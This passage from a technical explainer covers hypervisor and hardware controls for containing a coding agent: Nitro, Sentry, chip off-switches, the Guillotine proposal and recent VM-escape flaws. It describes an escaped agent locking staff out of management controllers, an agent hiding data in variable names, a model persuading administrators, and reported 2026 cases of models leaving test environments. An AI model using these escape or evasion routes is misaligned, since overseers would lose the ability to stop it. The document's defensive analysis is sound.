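Amazon has used a related design in its cloud since 2017. An ordinary server handles networking, storage and management in software that runs on the host alongside the hypervisor. Amazon's Nitro system moves most of those jobs to separate cards with their own processors. The remaining hypervisor is a reduced version of KVM with no network software and no command line for staff to log in to.

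When a customer asks Amazon to stop a virtual machine, the request goes to a controller on one of these cards, which passes it to the hypervisor. According to Amazon, the hypervisor waits for such commands and never contacts the management system itself. This gives an intruder who reaches the hypervisor fewer ways to attack the rest of the cloud. A separate security chip keeps the main processor from altering the server's firmware and can hold the processor in reset while the system checks that firmware.

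Amazon also rents whole servers without its hypervisor. The company could run KVM on one of them and put `agent-vm` on top. If the agent escaped and took over KVM, the company could still ask Amazon to stop the server, because that request doesn't go through the company's hypervisor. The customer gets a second layer of control without having to own any hardware, but that layer relies entirely on Amazon's equipment and on the security of the customer's Amazon account.

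Nitro controls a server's access to networks and storage, but it isn't designed to evaluate an agent's exchanges with a model. Sentry reads those exchanges and applies rules to them, so it can catch more but needs much more software on the card. Nitro has a longer record. In 2023, the security company NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design on Amazon's behalf and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claim that its staff cannot access customers' data. The review did not measure how quickly or reliably Nitro could stop a hostile machine.

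### How independent the layers are

A second layer helps most when it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Suppose the hypervisor's stop command fails in 1 attack out of 100, and so does the management controller's. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in 1 attack out of 10,000. But if the intruder has stolen an administrator's account that works on both controls in 1 attack out of 200, both fail together in at least 1 attack out of 200, or at least 50 times as often.

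Management controllers have been a weak point. Several server manufacturers use MegaRAC, controller firmware from AMI. In June 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a MegaRAC flaw to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited. The flaw let an attacker who could reach the controller bypass its login and take full control. The attacker could then switch the server on or off, install malware beneath the operating system, or damage the server so it would no longer start.

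A compromised controller could block an operator's command to power off an agent's server, falsely report that the command had worked, or switch the server back on later. Buying servers from two manufacturers might not help, because both might use AMI's firmware. Operators need to install firmware updates promptly, keep controllers off the public internet, and check that the server is off at the outlet, which runs different software.

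On many servers, an administrator on the host can change the controller's accounts through a connection on the main board, without knowing the controller's password. Code that escaped from `agent-vm` and gained administrator rights on the host could use this connection to lock staff out of the controller. Some controllers let the operator restrict the connection, and the company should do so before running agents on the server.

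Shared networks create a similar problem. The hypervisor's tools, the management controllers, the outlets and the switches are often on one management network. An intruder who disrupts that network could block remote use of all four at once, and an agent asked to maintain the company's servers might already have access to it. Many companies also use a single sign-on service for all their tools. If that service fails or an intruder takes over an administrator's account, having four separate controls provides little protection.

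Sentry separates the monitor from the agent's server, but Nvidia makes both. Hardwareluxx notes this double role and says it is unclear whether Sentry can reliably detect unwanted behaviour. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, cites a critical flaw that researchers found in 2025 in Nvidia's software for running containers on GPUs. The flaw allowed code to escape from a container. He argues that a flaw in software beneath nearly every AI workload puts the whole industry at risk. That flaw was not in BlueField, but a faulty update or a stolen signing key at one supplier could affect both the servers and the cards that monitor them.

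The company can strengthen these controls without buying different equipment for every layer. It can give the power outlets a separate network and separate accounts, and keep those accounts out of the single sign-on service. It can also ensure that no one can change every layer alone. Somebody with access to the building should know which cables to pull. Guillotine, a proposed hypervisor for hostile AI models, would include physical switches.

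Staff should also rehearse several failures at once. They could turn off the hypervisor's management tools and the sign-on service, then try to stop a test server within a set time. Testing each control while everything else works would not reveal that they all depend on the same login.

### Off switches built into chips

All of these controls belong to whoever operates the server, so they don't help if the operator refuses to stop an agent or if somebody has stolen or smuggled the hardware. Some researchers have therefore proposed controls inside AI chips that would work even against the chip's owner.

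Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, argued for hardware controls in 2024. That year, James Petrie proposed offline licensing, in which a chip would need a digitally signed licence to run at full capability. Each licence would allow a limited amount of use. The chip would check the signature itself, so it would not need a permanent connection to the issuer. If the issuer stopped renewing the licence, the chip would stop running at full capability when the current one ran out.

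Supporters see this mainly as a way to enforce export controls and future agreements on AI. It could also disable chips that an agent or a criminal had obtained through a company that no longer controlled them. It would be a poor emergency stop, because a chip with a 30-day licence could run for another 28 days if the issuer withdrew its approval on the second day. Shorter licences would reduce this delay, but a fault at the issuer would then shut down legitimate users sooner. A skilled owner with physical access to the chip might also bypass the check.

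In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that a permanent feature outside the owner's control would create a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government plan for encryption hardware with built-in government access, in which researchers found security flaws. He contrasted kill switches and backdoors with features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, which the owner chooses to use.

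Nvidia had commercial reasons to object. Chinese regulators had just summoned it over alleged security risks in a chip made for their market, and members of the US Congress had introduced a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. But the technical objection doesn't depend on Nvidia's motives. If one signing key can disable chips in thousands of data centres, an attacker who stole it could disable them all, including those in hospitals and power companies. Proponents answer that several parties could each hold part of the key, and that governments should fund security research before requiring such a system. Splitting the key would make misuse harder but would also slow down an urgent stop.

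By late 2026, no AI chip on general sale seemed to have a compulsory off switch of this kind. Nvidia had developed optional software that could help customers verify where their chips were, and it had introduced Sentry. As Hardwareluxx notes, Sentry's controls are on a separate DPU rather than the GPU, and the operator decides what its rules allow. Nvidia can therefore sell a hardware stop for agents and still oppose one that someone other than the owner could use.

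## Guillotine, a hypervisor designed for hostile AI models

Sentry and Nitro add separate hardware to servers that otherwise run ordinary software. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes going further by designing the processor, the hypervisor, and the data centre's power and network connections together, solely to contain a dangerous AI model. The three computer scientists, from Harvard and Princeton, presented it at a workshop in May 2025. Their paper describes no prototype, and nobody seems to have published an implementation since.

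Guillotine has four layers, and its designers call each of them a hypervisor. The first is software that handles the model's requests, which is close to the usual meaning of the word. The others are a special processor, physical kill switches and the people who operate them, and laws that would force developers to use the system.

### The threat model

Guillotine treats a trained model already in use as the attacker. Mickens and colleagues assume that the model may study its surroundings for a way out, persuade staff to help it, or try to rewrite itself to become more capable. Guillotine therefore contains the model itself, whereas `agent-vm` contains only the model's tools. Suppose the company moves its open model from `model-vm` to a Guillotine server, along with the harness. The tools stay in `agent-vm` on another server, and the harness reaches them over the network.

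The trusted computing base includes the hypervisor software, the special processor, the kill switches and a program that detects misbehaviour. Mickens and colleagues only partly trust the human administrators, so several administrators must agree on important decisions.

### Separate cores for the model and the hypervisor

On an ordinary server, a guest and its hypervisor take turns on the same processor cores. Each leaves traces in the core's caches and in the circuits that predict what a program will do next. Guest code can't read the hypervisor's memory, but these traces may act as a side channel, letting the guest work out what the hypervisor has been doing by timing its own operations.

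Guillotine removes the shared parts. The model runs only on "model cores" and the hypervisor only on "hypervisor cores", each group with its own caches and memory. No connection runs from a model core to the hypervisor's memory. In the other direction, private connections let a hypervisor core:

- pause a model core;
- read and change the registers of a paused core;
- set watchpoints, which react when the model runs certain code or uses certain memory;
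- lock the core's memory settings so that the model can't add or alter executable code;
- clear the caches and other internal state, where a model might hide information for itself;
- run a paused core one instruction at a time, or let it resume normally;
- cut the core's power.

A hypervisor core can also read and write the model's memory while the model cores are paused.

KVM can do most of these things too, but it has to interrupt a core before it can use that core again, and a malicious guest can sometimes prevent this. A Guillotine hypervisor has its own core to run on, whatever the model is doing.

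The separation also makes the hypervisor simpler. In Popek and Goldberg's account, a hypervisor keeps control of memory because sensitive instructions trap. A model core needs no such traps, since none of its instructions can reach the hypervisor's state. The hypervisor doesn't have to schedule several guests on one core or simulate interrupts for them. Mickens and colleagues want this smaller program to be formally verified, which means proving mathematically that it behaves as specified. *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads*, a review by the hypervisor vendor Edera, calls this simplification the most valuable idea in the proposal.

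The ban on new executable code is meant to keep the model from improving itself by injecting code, but the model could still run new code if the harness is written in Python. The model core would then already contain an interpreter, which reads new programs as data and runs them without creating executable memory. The ban also doesn't cover changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine most of its behaviour, because they are data. Mickens and colleagues want to protect the memory that holds the weights too, but they don't explain how this would work when the weights are in a GPU.

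### Requests through ports

A model core can't contact a network card, disk or GPU directly. It has to use a port, which is permission from the hypervisor to use one particular device. Each port has an address in a small area of memory that the model and the hypervisor share. If the coding agent wants to run a test in `agent-vm`, the request goes as follows:

1. The harness, running on a model core, writes the request to the shared memory.
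2. Writing to the port's address interrupts a hypervisor core.
3. The hypervisor core reads the request and decides whether to allow it.
4. If it does, the hypervisor core sends the request through the network card itself.
5. It puts the reply in the shared memory and interrupts the model core.

The hypervisor can therefore read, change or record everything that passes between the model and the outside world. This rules out passthrough. The hardware also limits how often a model core can interrupt a hypervisor core, so a flood of requests can't keep the hypervisor too busy to do anything else.

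When a Guillotine hypervisor opens an encrypted connection, its security certificate identifies it as one, so the computer at the other end can detect that it may be dealing with a dangerous model. Guillotine hypervisors refuse connections from one another, to keep models from working together to improve themselves. Two models could still exchange messages through a shared file store or an email account if their hypervisors allowed access to it.

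### Six isolation levels

Mickens and colleagues define six levels of isolation, from normal use to the destruction of the data centre.

| Level | What happens | How staff can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | The model uses its ports under normal monitoring | Not applicable |
| 2. Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or records more | By changing a setting |
| 3. Severed | The model loses all its ports, but its cores stay on | By restoring the ports |
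| 4. Offline | All cores lose power, and switches physically disconnect the power and network cables | By reconnecting the cables and restarting |
| 5. Decapitation | As for offline, but the switches damage the cables | By replacing the cables |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware and the systems that support it | They can't |

Severed is the most useful level for investigators. It preserves the model's memory, which is lost at level 4, so staff can copy it much as they would copy the memory of `agent-vm` after cutting its network and pausing it. They can also send the model simulated replies. For example, if the coding agent asks to delete a customer record, the hypervisor could report that the deletion succeeded and record what the agent does next.

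The hypervisor software can move the model to a stricter level by itself but can never relax the level. If the detector raises an alarm, the control console carries out the change. The console is an administrators' computer with a private connection to the hypervisor cores. If the hypervisor fails an internal check or encounters an unexpected hardware error, it reboots into level 4. Administrators can vote to change the level in either direction from the console.

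The rules for moving to a stricter level are the same whether or not staff can reverse the move. The number of administrators needed to restrict a network port is also enough to order the destruction of the building, which may contain other customers' servers and the evidence of what went wrong. A safer version would require more votes for levels 5 and 6 and prevent software from triggering them. Destroying the building would also achieve little if the model had already copied itself elsewhere. Mickens and colleagues present levels 5 and 6 as a last defence for when the other layers have failed.

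### The heartbeat

An attacker might try to cut the control console off from the hypervisor to prevent administrators from ordering a stop. Guillotine guards against this with a heartbeat, a short message that the hypervisor cores and the console regularly send each other. If either side stops receiving it, the system goes to level 4.

Mickens and colleagues don't say how often the messages should be sent or how many may go missing, but these choices strongly affect how often the system would go offline by accident. Suppose the console sends one message per second and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being lost. If a single missing message took the system offline, this would happen about 86 times a day. If it took three in a row, random losses would cause an outage about once in 32 years, but the system would wait up to three or four seconds before going offline. Outages would be more frequent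 than this in practice because losses tend to cluster, as when a loose cable drops every message for a minute.

Anyone who can damage the connection can also shut the system down. The model can't reach this connection directly, but it might find a request that makes the hypervisor crash. The outage could be serious if a hospital depended on the model, and bringing the model back would require five administrators to agree. Mickens and colleagues defend their voting rule as a deliberate bias towards safety, but the heartbeat has the same bias, and an attacker could exploit it to cause disruption.

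The heartbeat shows only that both sides are running and connected, so an intruder who controlled the hypervisor could keep sending it. The console normally operates the kill switches, and it is unclear what would operate them if the console failed. One solution would be a switch that stays closed only while it receives a signal and automatically disconnects the cables when the signal stops.

### How seven administrators vote

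Guillotine has seven administrators. At least five must agree to relax the isolation level, and at least three to make it stricter. They vote through a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that protects cryptographic keys. The rule is meant to hold even if the model has won over some of the administrators.

Suppose each administrator has a 0.1 probability of being corrupted, independently of the others, and that corrupted administrators all vote the same way. The probability that at least *k* of the seven are corrupted is the sum, for *i* from *k* to 7, of

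C(7, *i*) × 0.1^*i* × 0.9^(7 − *i*)

where C(7, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from seven. For *k* = 5 this gives 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷, or about 0.00018.

| Failure | Corrupted administrators needed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| They release a dangerous model | 5 | 0.018% |
| They block a necessary restriction | 5 | 0.018% |
| They restrict a harmless model | 3 | 2.6% |
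| They block a justified release | 3 | 2.6% |

The first two probabilities are equal because honest administrators need three votes to restrict the model, and they fall short only when at least five of the seven are corrupted. The two dangerous failures are about 145 times less likely than the two that only interrupt service. Mickens and colleagues intended this bias, although a malicious restriction is much worse if it puts the model at level 6.

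These figures assume that the administrators are persuaded independently of one another, which is a poor assumption if one persuasive model approaches all seven. In the extreme case, the model has a 10 per cent chance of finding an argument that convinces everyone and otherwise convinces no one. The risk of a wrongful release is then 10 per cent, the same as the risk that any given administrator is persuaded.

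Even a small risk shared by all the administrators has a large effect. Suppose in 2 per cent of cases the model finds an argument that has an 80 per cent chance of convincing each administrator, and in the other cases the chance is 10 per cent, as before. The average administrator's risk rises only from 10 to 11.4 per cent, but the probability of a wrongful release rises from 0.018 per cent to about 1.7 per cent, nearly 100 times as high.

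*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to worry about this. In the experiments, AI systems and people tried to change participants' views on UK policy in text conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of people tested, including elite debaters, and had a significant advantage in 45 of the 49 subgroups of participants. Of the participants initially opposed to a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. But the participants had little at stake and no training in resisting persuasion, so the experiments don't show how often security staff would release a dangerous model.

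When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's messages to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. As a precaution, a company could similarly limit how much a suspect model can write to administrators, or keep it from contacting them at all.

At the same workshop, Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, criticised a similar assumption about groups of servers that vote. Standard methods tolerate a fixed number of faulty servers and assume the faults are independent, but one software update or newly discovered flaw can affect many servers at once. They also calculated that a group can protect data better if every deciding majority must include at least one server known to be reliable. Guillotine could similarly require one of the five votes for release to come from someone who has never read the model's output.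 That person should also use separate evidence, because a false report from the detector could mislead all seven administrators even if the model persuaded none of them.

### Laws to make developers use it

Guillotine can't contain a model that its owner runs on ordinary servers. Mickens and colleagues therefore propose that governments require the riskiest models to run on a Guillotine-style system and specify how companies must build one. They note that the European Union's AI Act already singles out models posing systemic risk and gives regulators access to technical documents and source code.

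Regulators would check compliance remotely and in person. Their computers could request attestation from a running model's server, which is a report, signed by the server's hardware, of the software it has loaded. Inspectors would visit to look for signs of tampering, test whether the kill switches still work, and check that no one had added hardware at the model's request. Mickens and colleagues compare these visits with inspections under nuclear weapons treaties. To offset the cost, they suggest a "safe harbour" rule that would reduce a company's legal liability for harm if the company had followed the required practices.

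No government seems to have adopted such a requirement, and it would be hard to enforce against an agent that had already left its developer's control. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that to shut down such an agent, someone has to trace the harm to it, find the hardware it runs on and whoever is responsible for it, and have the power to force that hardware off. Even if investigators managed the first two steps, they might be unable to force off hardware in a foreign data centre.

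### Custom processors and the cost of checking a GPU

The workshop was meant for early ideas, and its call for papers favoured work "likely to stimulate reflection and discussion" (quoted by Brooker, 2025, who attended). The lack of a prototype is therefore unsurprising, but it leaves the main engineering claims untested.

The largest obstacle is the processor, because ordinary processors lack the separate memory systems and private connections that are central to Guillotine's design. *Governed MCP* (2026), which presents a different control system for agents, wrongly describes Guillotine as running on existing processors, with custom chips as a later goal. Guillotine's hardware must also resist tampering. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, reports that leading firms expect developing tamper resistance against state-level attackers to take 18 months to 4 years.

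A company can imitate a small part of the design today by reserving certain cores for `agent-vm`, which keeps other guests off them. But KVM still runs on those cores whenever `agent-vm` exits, and `agent-vm` usually shares a large cache and the main memory with the rest of the server.

Checking every GPU command could slow the model down. Suppose the model takes 20 milliseconds to produce each token (a word or part of a word) and sends the GPU 500 commands to do it. If the GPU has to wait 10 microseconds while a hypervisor core checks each command, every token takes 25 milliseconds, or 25 per cent longer. Sending commands in groups would reduce the delay, but each group would be harder to check. Edera also warns of a bottleneck and notes that the proposal doesn't discuss performance. Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run but don't estimate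 by how much.

A second problem with treating the GPU as a device is that most of the model's computation happens there. The hypervisor's detailed powers, such as pausing and single-stepping, apply to model cores, and pausing those cores might leave a GPU program running, as with `model-vm`. Large models also run on several GPUs that exchange data directly, and the proposal doesn't explain how a hypervisor core would monitor those exchanges.

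A GPU is also more complicated than a disk. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small management cores in each GPU, and some of them form a processor with full access to the GPU, including its memory. Guillotine would have to trust the software on those cores, but the cores might also be a good place to add the missing controls.

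### A detector that everything depends on

The isolation levels are useful only if something recognises when to change them. Mickens and colleagues specify what information the misbehaviour detector receives and what happens after its verdict, but they leave how it decides as a black box. They say that defining rogue behaviour is a subtle question for several disciplines, and that their contribution is to give the detector reliable observations and enforce its verdict.

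The Guillotine paper outlines some possible detectors. One kind examines the model's internal calculations and changes or interrupts those associated with harmful output. Another examines only the model's inputs and outputs, and blocks suspicious prompts or removes dangerous content from replies. According to the paper, the best method depends on the model. Edera objects that a supposedly general system might then need a new detector for each type of model.

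The detector also conflicts with the aim of keeping the hypervisor small and proven. It is part of the hypervisor software and the trusted computing base, yet it has to interpret data from a hostile model. For this reason, Livewire ran its interpreting software as a separate process with few privileges. If the detector is a large AI model, nobody currently knows how to prove that it will recognise misbehaviour, even if developers verify the code around it.

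Some harm could pass through permitted ports. Edera gives the example of a model that influences people by writing convincing emails, without escaping. After Schneier publicised the proposal in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (2025), a reader of his blog argued that any channel able to carry useful information can also carry hidden messages. For example, the coding agent might encode a stolen password in its variable names. Filtering could make this harder, but blocking every way of hiding a message would also block the agent's ordinary work.

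Edera also thought cutting cables and burning buildings sounded more like science fiction than engineering. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had left test environments and broken into other companies' servers. Mickens recalled in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that, only a year earlier, some people had dismissed such concerns as "sci-fi". He added that a key challenge is getting developers to use the safety mechanisms researchers propose.

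The incidents make the threat more credible, but they don't show that containing it requires a new processor. Anthropic attributed its cases to human error involving an evaluation partner. An administrator who mistakenly gave a model a port to the open internet could cause the same problem on Guillotine.

### Related designs since 2025

Later researchers have developed parts of the idea separately. *Airlock* (2026) also treats the agent as potentially malicious. The agent has to reach the outside world through a separate virtual machine, which runs the program that enforces the rules on the agent. This setup resembles Guillotine's ports. Airlock is also designed to protect the enforcing program from a compromised hypervisor by using confidential VMs, whose memory the processor protects from the host.

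Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each AI chip, so that an attacker with physical access would have to defeat many controls instead of one. The chip would need authorisation to run, as in his earlier proposal for offline licensing. This could require several parties to agree, as in Guillotine's vote. But his main concern is people using chips without permission, so the design doesn't include a way to inspect what a model is doing.

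In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) propose slowing a model by restricting the GPU's fast internal memory with circuits that software can't reach. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, shrinking one cache to an eighth of its size cut performance by up to 80 per cent while the model was reading a prompt. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly had a similar effect while the model was writing its reply. The model settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 processor cycles, roughly a tenth of a millisecond or less.

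This would need far less new hardware than Guillotine, and it would let operators respond gradually when they were unsure about a threat. Like Guillotine, it leaves detection to another system. An 80 per cent cut would stretch a 10-second reply to about 50 seconds, giving staff more time to investigate. But like throttling a virtual processor, it would do little against a short harmful command.

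## How the isolation can fail, and how smaller hypervisors reduce the risk

Until somebody builds a system like Guillotine, the company has to contain `agent-vm` with an ordinary processor and hypervisor. Its control depends on five assumptions. If any of them is false, the company may no longer be able to stop the guest, keep it from learning data that belongs to others (secrecy), or keep it from changing anything outside its allotment (isolation).

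| Assumption | Example of a failure | Secrecy | Isolation | Ability to stop the guest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code the guest can reach has no exploitable flaw | Guest code takes over the host | Lost | Lost | Lost, except through separate hardware |
| Shared processor parts leak nothing harmful | The guest works out a key in the host's memory | Partly lost | Kept | Kept, unless the guest learns a management password |
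| The host confines every device | A GPU overwrites the hypervisor's memory | Lost | Lost | Lost, except through separate hardware |
| The firmware is honest | Altered firmware loads an altered hypervisor | Lost | Lost | Lost, perhaps including some hardware controls |
| The configuration is correct | The guest can reach the management tools | Depends on the mistake | Depends on the mistake | Depends on the mistake |

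When isolation fails, the company usually loses the ability to shut the agent down too. A leak is less serious in this respect, because a guest that has read somebody's password is still running inside its virtual machine, and `virsh destroy` still stops it.

The company can also lose the ability to stop a guest that has not escaped. A guest can trap a processor core, as described earlier, or exploit a flaw that makes the host hang. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64561* describes one such flaw, in KVM's memory management, that could cause instability or a denial of service. A hung host can't carry out any command. If the host crashes, the agent's virtual machine stops, but so does every other guest, and a scheduler may restart the agent on another server.

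The company can do little to check two of the assumptions itself. Firmware runs before the hypervisor and loads it, so the hypervisor cannot reliably check whether the firmware can be trusted. The flaws in management controllers show that firmware can be a weak point. Device isolation depends on both the IOMMU and the host's drivers correctly handling whatever a device sends them.

Configuration is easier to check, because staff can list the guest's shared folders, network routes, devices and credentials, and remove any that the agent doesn't need. Developers' reports from 2026 show that current models can get out of a sandbox that has a flaw or a configuration mistake, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

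### Flaws in the code that a guest can reach

Whenever `agent-vm` writes to its simulated disk or sends a network packet, software on the host interprets data the guest chose. A bug in that software can let the guest corrupt the host's memory and, in the worst case, run its own code on the host.

In March 2025, VMware's owner, Broadcom, published an advisory, *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025), describing three flaws in the isolation of VMware's virtual machines. The first let an administrator of a virtual machine run code on the host as the VMX process, which does roughly what QEMU does for a KVM guest. The second let code in that process write to the hypervisor's kernel and so escape the process's sandbox. The third leaked the process's memory to the guest.

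When Broadcom released the patches, it had information suggesting that attackers had already used all three flaws, and it offered no workaround. Even customers who installed every update on the day it appeared had been exposed. Exploiting the first flaw required administrator rights in the guest, which the coding agent has from the start.

Researchers disclosed several serious flaws in 2026 in KVM, in Firecracker and in the Linux kernel beneath them. The Hacker News (2026) calls ITScape the first publicly demonstrated escape from a KVM guest on an Arm processor. Januscape followed on Intel and AMD processors in July, according to SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*. Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* describes another KVM flaw, on AMD processors, from November. A Linux flaw named PwnEscape became public in October, and iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape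 Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that a researcher used it to take over a host from a Firecracker guest. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced a flaw in Firecracker's own code in April (*CVE-2026-5747*, 2026).

| Flaw | Affected part | Class of error | Consequence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker flaw, April | Optional code for connecting devices | Out-of-bounds write | The guest can crash Firecracker or possibly run code on the host | Update Firecracker, or leave the option off |
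| ITScape, June | KVM's simulated interrupt controller on Arm | Race condition | The guest can escape to the host | Update the host's kernel |
| Januscape, July | An older part of KVM's memory management | Use after free | The guest can take over the host | Update the host's kernel |
| PwnEscape, October | The host kernel's network code | Missing check on data from the guest | The guest can read host memory and, in a laboratory, took over the host | Update the host's kernel and restart |
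| AMD flaw, November | KVM's support for nested virtual machines | Use after free | The guest can read and change host memory, including other guests' memory | Turn off nesting and restart, then update when a fixed kernel is available |

In an out-of-bounds write, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for the data. A race condition is an error that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. In a use after free, a program keeps using memory it has already given up, which may by then hold something else.

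The evidence of actual harm from these flaws is weaker than their severity scores suggest. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known attacks using Januscape, although a public demonstration existed. According to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*, the PwnEscape researchers read host memory on the live servers of Vercel, a cloud company that had offered rewards for breaking its sandbox, but took over a whole host only on their own laboratory machines. iTnews reported that they ran Firecracker on those machines as an administrator and without its usual safeguards. AWS said that PwnEscape did not affect its services.

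Januscape and the November flaw both involve nested virtualization, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media that most ordinary installations never run the code behind Januscape, but that nesting forces KVM to use it. A coding agent that fixes a web shop doesn't need nesting, so the company running it can turn nesting off on the host and prevent the agent from exploiting flaws of this kind.

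Code that has been in use for years can still have vulnerabilities. Januscape had been in Linux since 2010. PwnEscape dates back to 2008, according to Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*, and it was in code that operators use every day to handle packets from guests.

AI is also making such flaws cheaper to find. Clubic reports that the PwnEscape researchers needed three days and less than $700 of requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although people directed the search and checked the results. AWS credits Anthropic with reporting the April flaw in Firecracker. Krell expects automated analysis to uncover more errors that are 10 or 15 years old over the following 12 to 18 months. Defenders can use the same tools, but a fix helps only after the operator installs it and restarts the host, so the time between discovery and restart matters more than before.

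### Leaks through shared processor parts

Ordinary servers have the side channels that Guillotine's separate cores are meant to remove. One class, Spectre, involves the branch predictor, the circuit that guesses which instructions a program will need next. The processor starts on those instructions early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces can remain. Researchers have known about Spectre since 2018, and Linux has defences against it.

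In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich found a gap in the defences, which they named VMScape. On the affected processors, a guest could influence the predictions the core made while running QEMU for that guest. According to *CVE-2025-40300 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), existing measures already protected the kernel and KVM. They did not protect QEMU well enough, because it runs outside the kernel as an ordinary process.

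Ubuntu's *VMSCAPE* (2025) lists the affected processors, including all five generations of AMD's Zen design and many from Intel. The demonstration leaked 32 bytes of QEMU's memory per second. Reading a gigabyte at that rate would take about a year, but a guest that had located a 256-bit encryption key, which is 32 bytes long, could read it in a second. QEMU's memory often contains nothing that valuable, but in some configurations it holds the keys to the guests' disks.

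Linux fixes VMScape in software by clearing the branch predictor after a guest has run and before QEMU continues. The processor makers considered this sufficient, so the fix needed no change to the processor's own code. In *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, Solar Designer (2025) points out that VMScape doesn't affect Xen, which handles a guest's device requests differently. Solar Designer also quotes a warning from the kernel's documentation that processors running two threads on one core at the same time need a further setting for complete protection.

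VMScape mainly threatens the company's secrets. The coding agent could not use it to change the host's memory or resist a forced stop. But if the leaked memory contained a password for the management tools, the agent could use that password to do damage indirectly, which is a good reason to keep such passwords off the hosts where agents run.

### Firecracker and the size of the reachable code

If errors are spread through the code, having less code is an obvious defence. Amazon took this approach with Firecracker, which it wrote for services that run small programs from many customers on the same server. Amazon kept KVM but replaced QEMU, which simulates a wide range of hardware that these customers never use (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, *Firecracker*, 2020).

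| | QEMU | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | More than 1.4 million | About 50,000 |
| Simulated devices | More than 40 | Network card, disk, serial port and part of a keyboard controller |
| Extra memory per virtual machine | About 131 MB | About 3 MB |
| Kinds of request to the host's kernel | Up to 270 | 24, when the jailer is in use |

These figures are from 2020, and both programs have changed since. The last row compares slightly different things, because 270 is the number of system calls QEMU can need and 24 is the number Firecracker's safeguards permit.

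Amazon also reduced the risk in ways that the line count doesn't measure. Firecracker gives the guest a plain disk made of numbered blocks and leaves the guest's kernel to organise files on it. Sharing a folder from the host would be more convenient, but it would expose the host's file system code to the guest. Amazon wrote Firecracker in Rust, a programming language whose rules prevent many out-of-bounds writes and use-after-free errors.

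A companion program, the jailer, restricts Firecracker before the guest starts. It removes Firecracker's administrator rights, limits it to the files this one guest needs, and blocks all but the 24 system calls. If a guest takes over the Firecracker process, it should still be confined by this second sandbox.

A Firecracker machine starts running the customer's program in less than 125 milliseconds, and one server can create up to 150 machines per second. In Agache and colleagues' tests, QEMU took about twice as long to start as a Firecracker process that was already set up. A thousand tool machines would need about 3 GB of extra memory with Firecracker, compared with 131 GB with QEMU.

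Low overhead helps security because an operator can give every task a new machine and delete it afterward. Amazon's Lambda service, which runs on Firecracker, keeps each environment for at most 12 hours. When the machine is deleted, an agent that has corrupted its guest loses whatever it left inside, though files in outside storage survive.

Firecracker has fewer features in return. In 2020 it could not start Windows, move a running machine to another host or give a guest a GPU. The lack of migration makes stopping a machine more dependable, because the machine can't move to another host while somebody is trying to stop it. The lack of GPU support rules Firecracker out for `model-vm`. Disk access was also slow, at about 13,000 small reads per second on hardware capable of 340,000, though Amazon planned to improve this.

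### What the line count leaves out

Firecracker has about 96 per cent less code than QEMU, but both setups also use KVM, which adds 120,000 lines that the guest can reach. Counting KVM, switching from QEMU to Firecracker cuts the total from about 1.52 million lines to 170,000, or by 89 per cent.

Both programs run on the host's Linux kernel, which Firecracker relies on to schedule processors, manage memory and carry network traffic. Agache and colleagues acknowledge that this gives Firecracker a larger trusted computing base. They preferred Linux's components because these had been used for decades and Amazon's staff knew how to operate them. PwnEscape showed the risk of that choice, since the flaw was in the host kernel's network code rather than in Firecracker or KVM. Vercel's sandbox used both programs, according to Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*.

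Some evidence also counts against the argument for fewer lines. Agache and colleagues cite a finding that only 3 per cent of kernel bugs are in code that programs use frequently. If so, which code a guest can reach matters more than how much code exists. Leaving out an old, unused device could remove more risk than its line count suggests.

Small programs also tend to grow. In 2020, Agache and colleagues listed PCI, a standard way of connecting devices, among the features that Firecracker did without. Developers later added it as an option to improve speed. The April 2026 flaw was in that option, so operators who had kept the default setting were not exposed. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), the jailer also had a flaw that could let a user overwrite files on the host under certain circumstances, and operators who could not update at once could restrict access to the jailer's folder.

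### gVisor

Google's gVisor reduces the reachable code in another way. An ordinary container sends its system calls straight to the host's kernel. gVisor puts a second kernel in between, written in Go and running as an ordinary program. When the coding agent opens a file, gVisor handles the request itself, using a much smaller set of system calls to the host's kernel.

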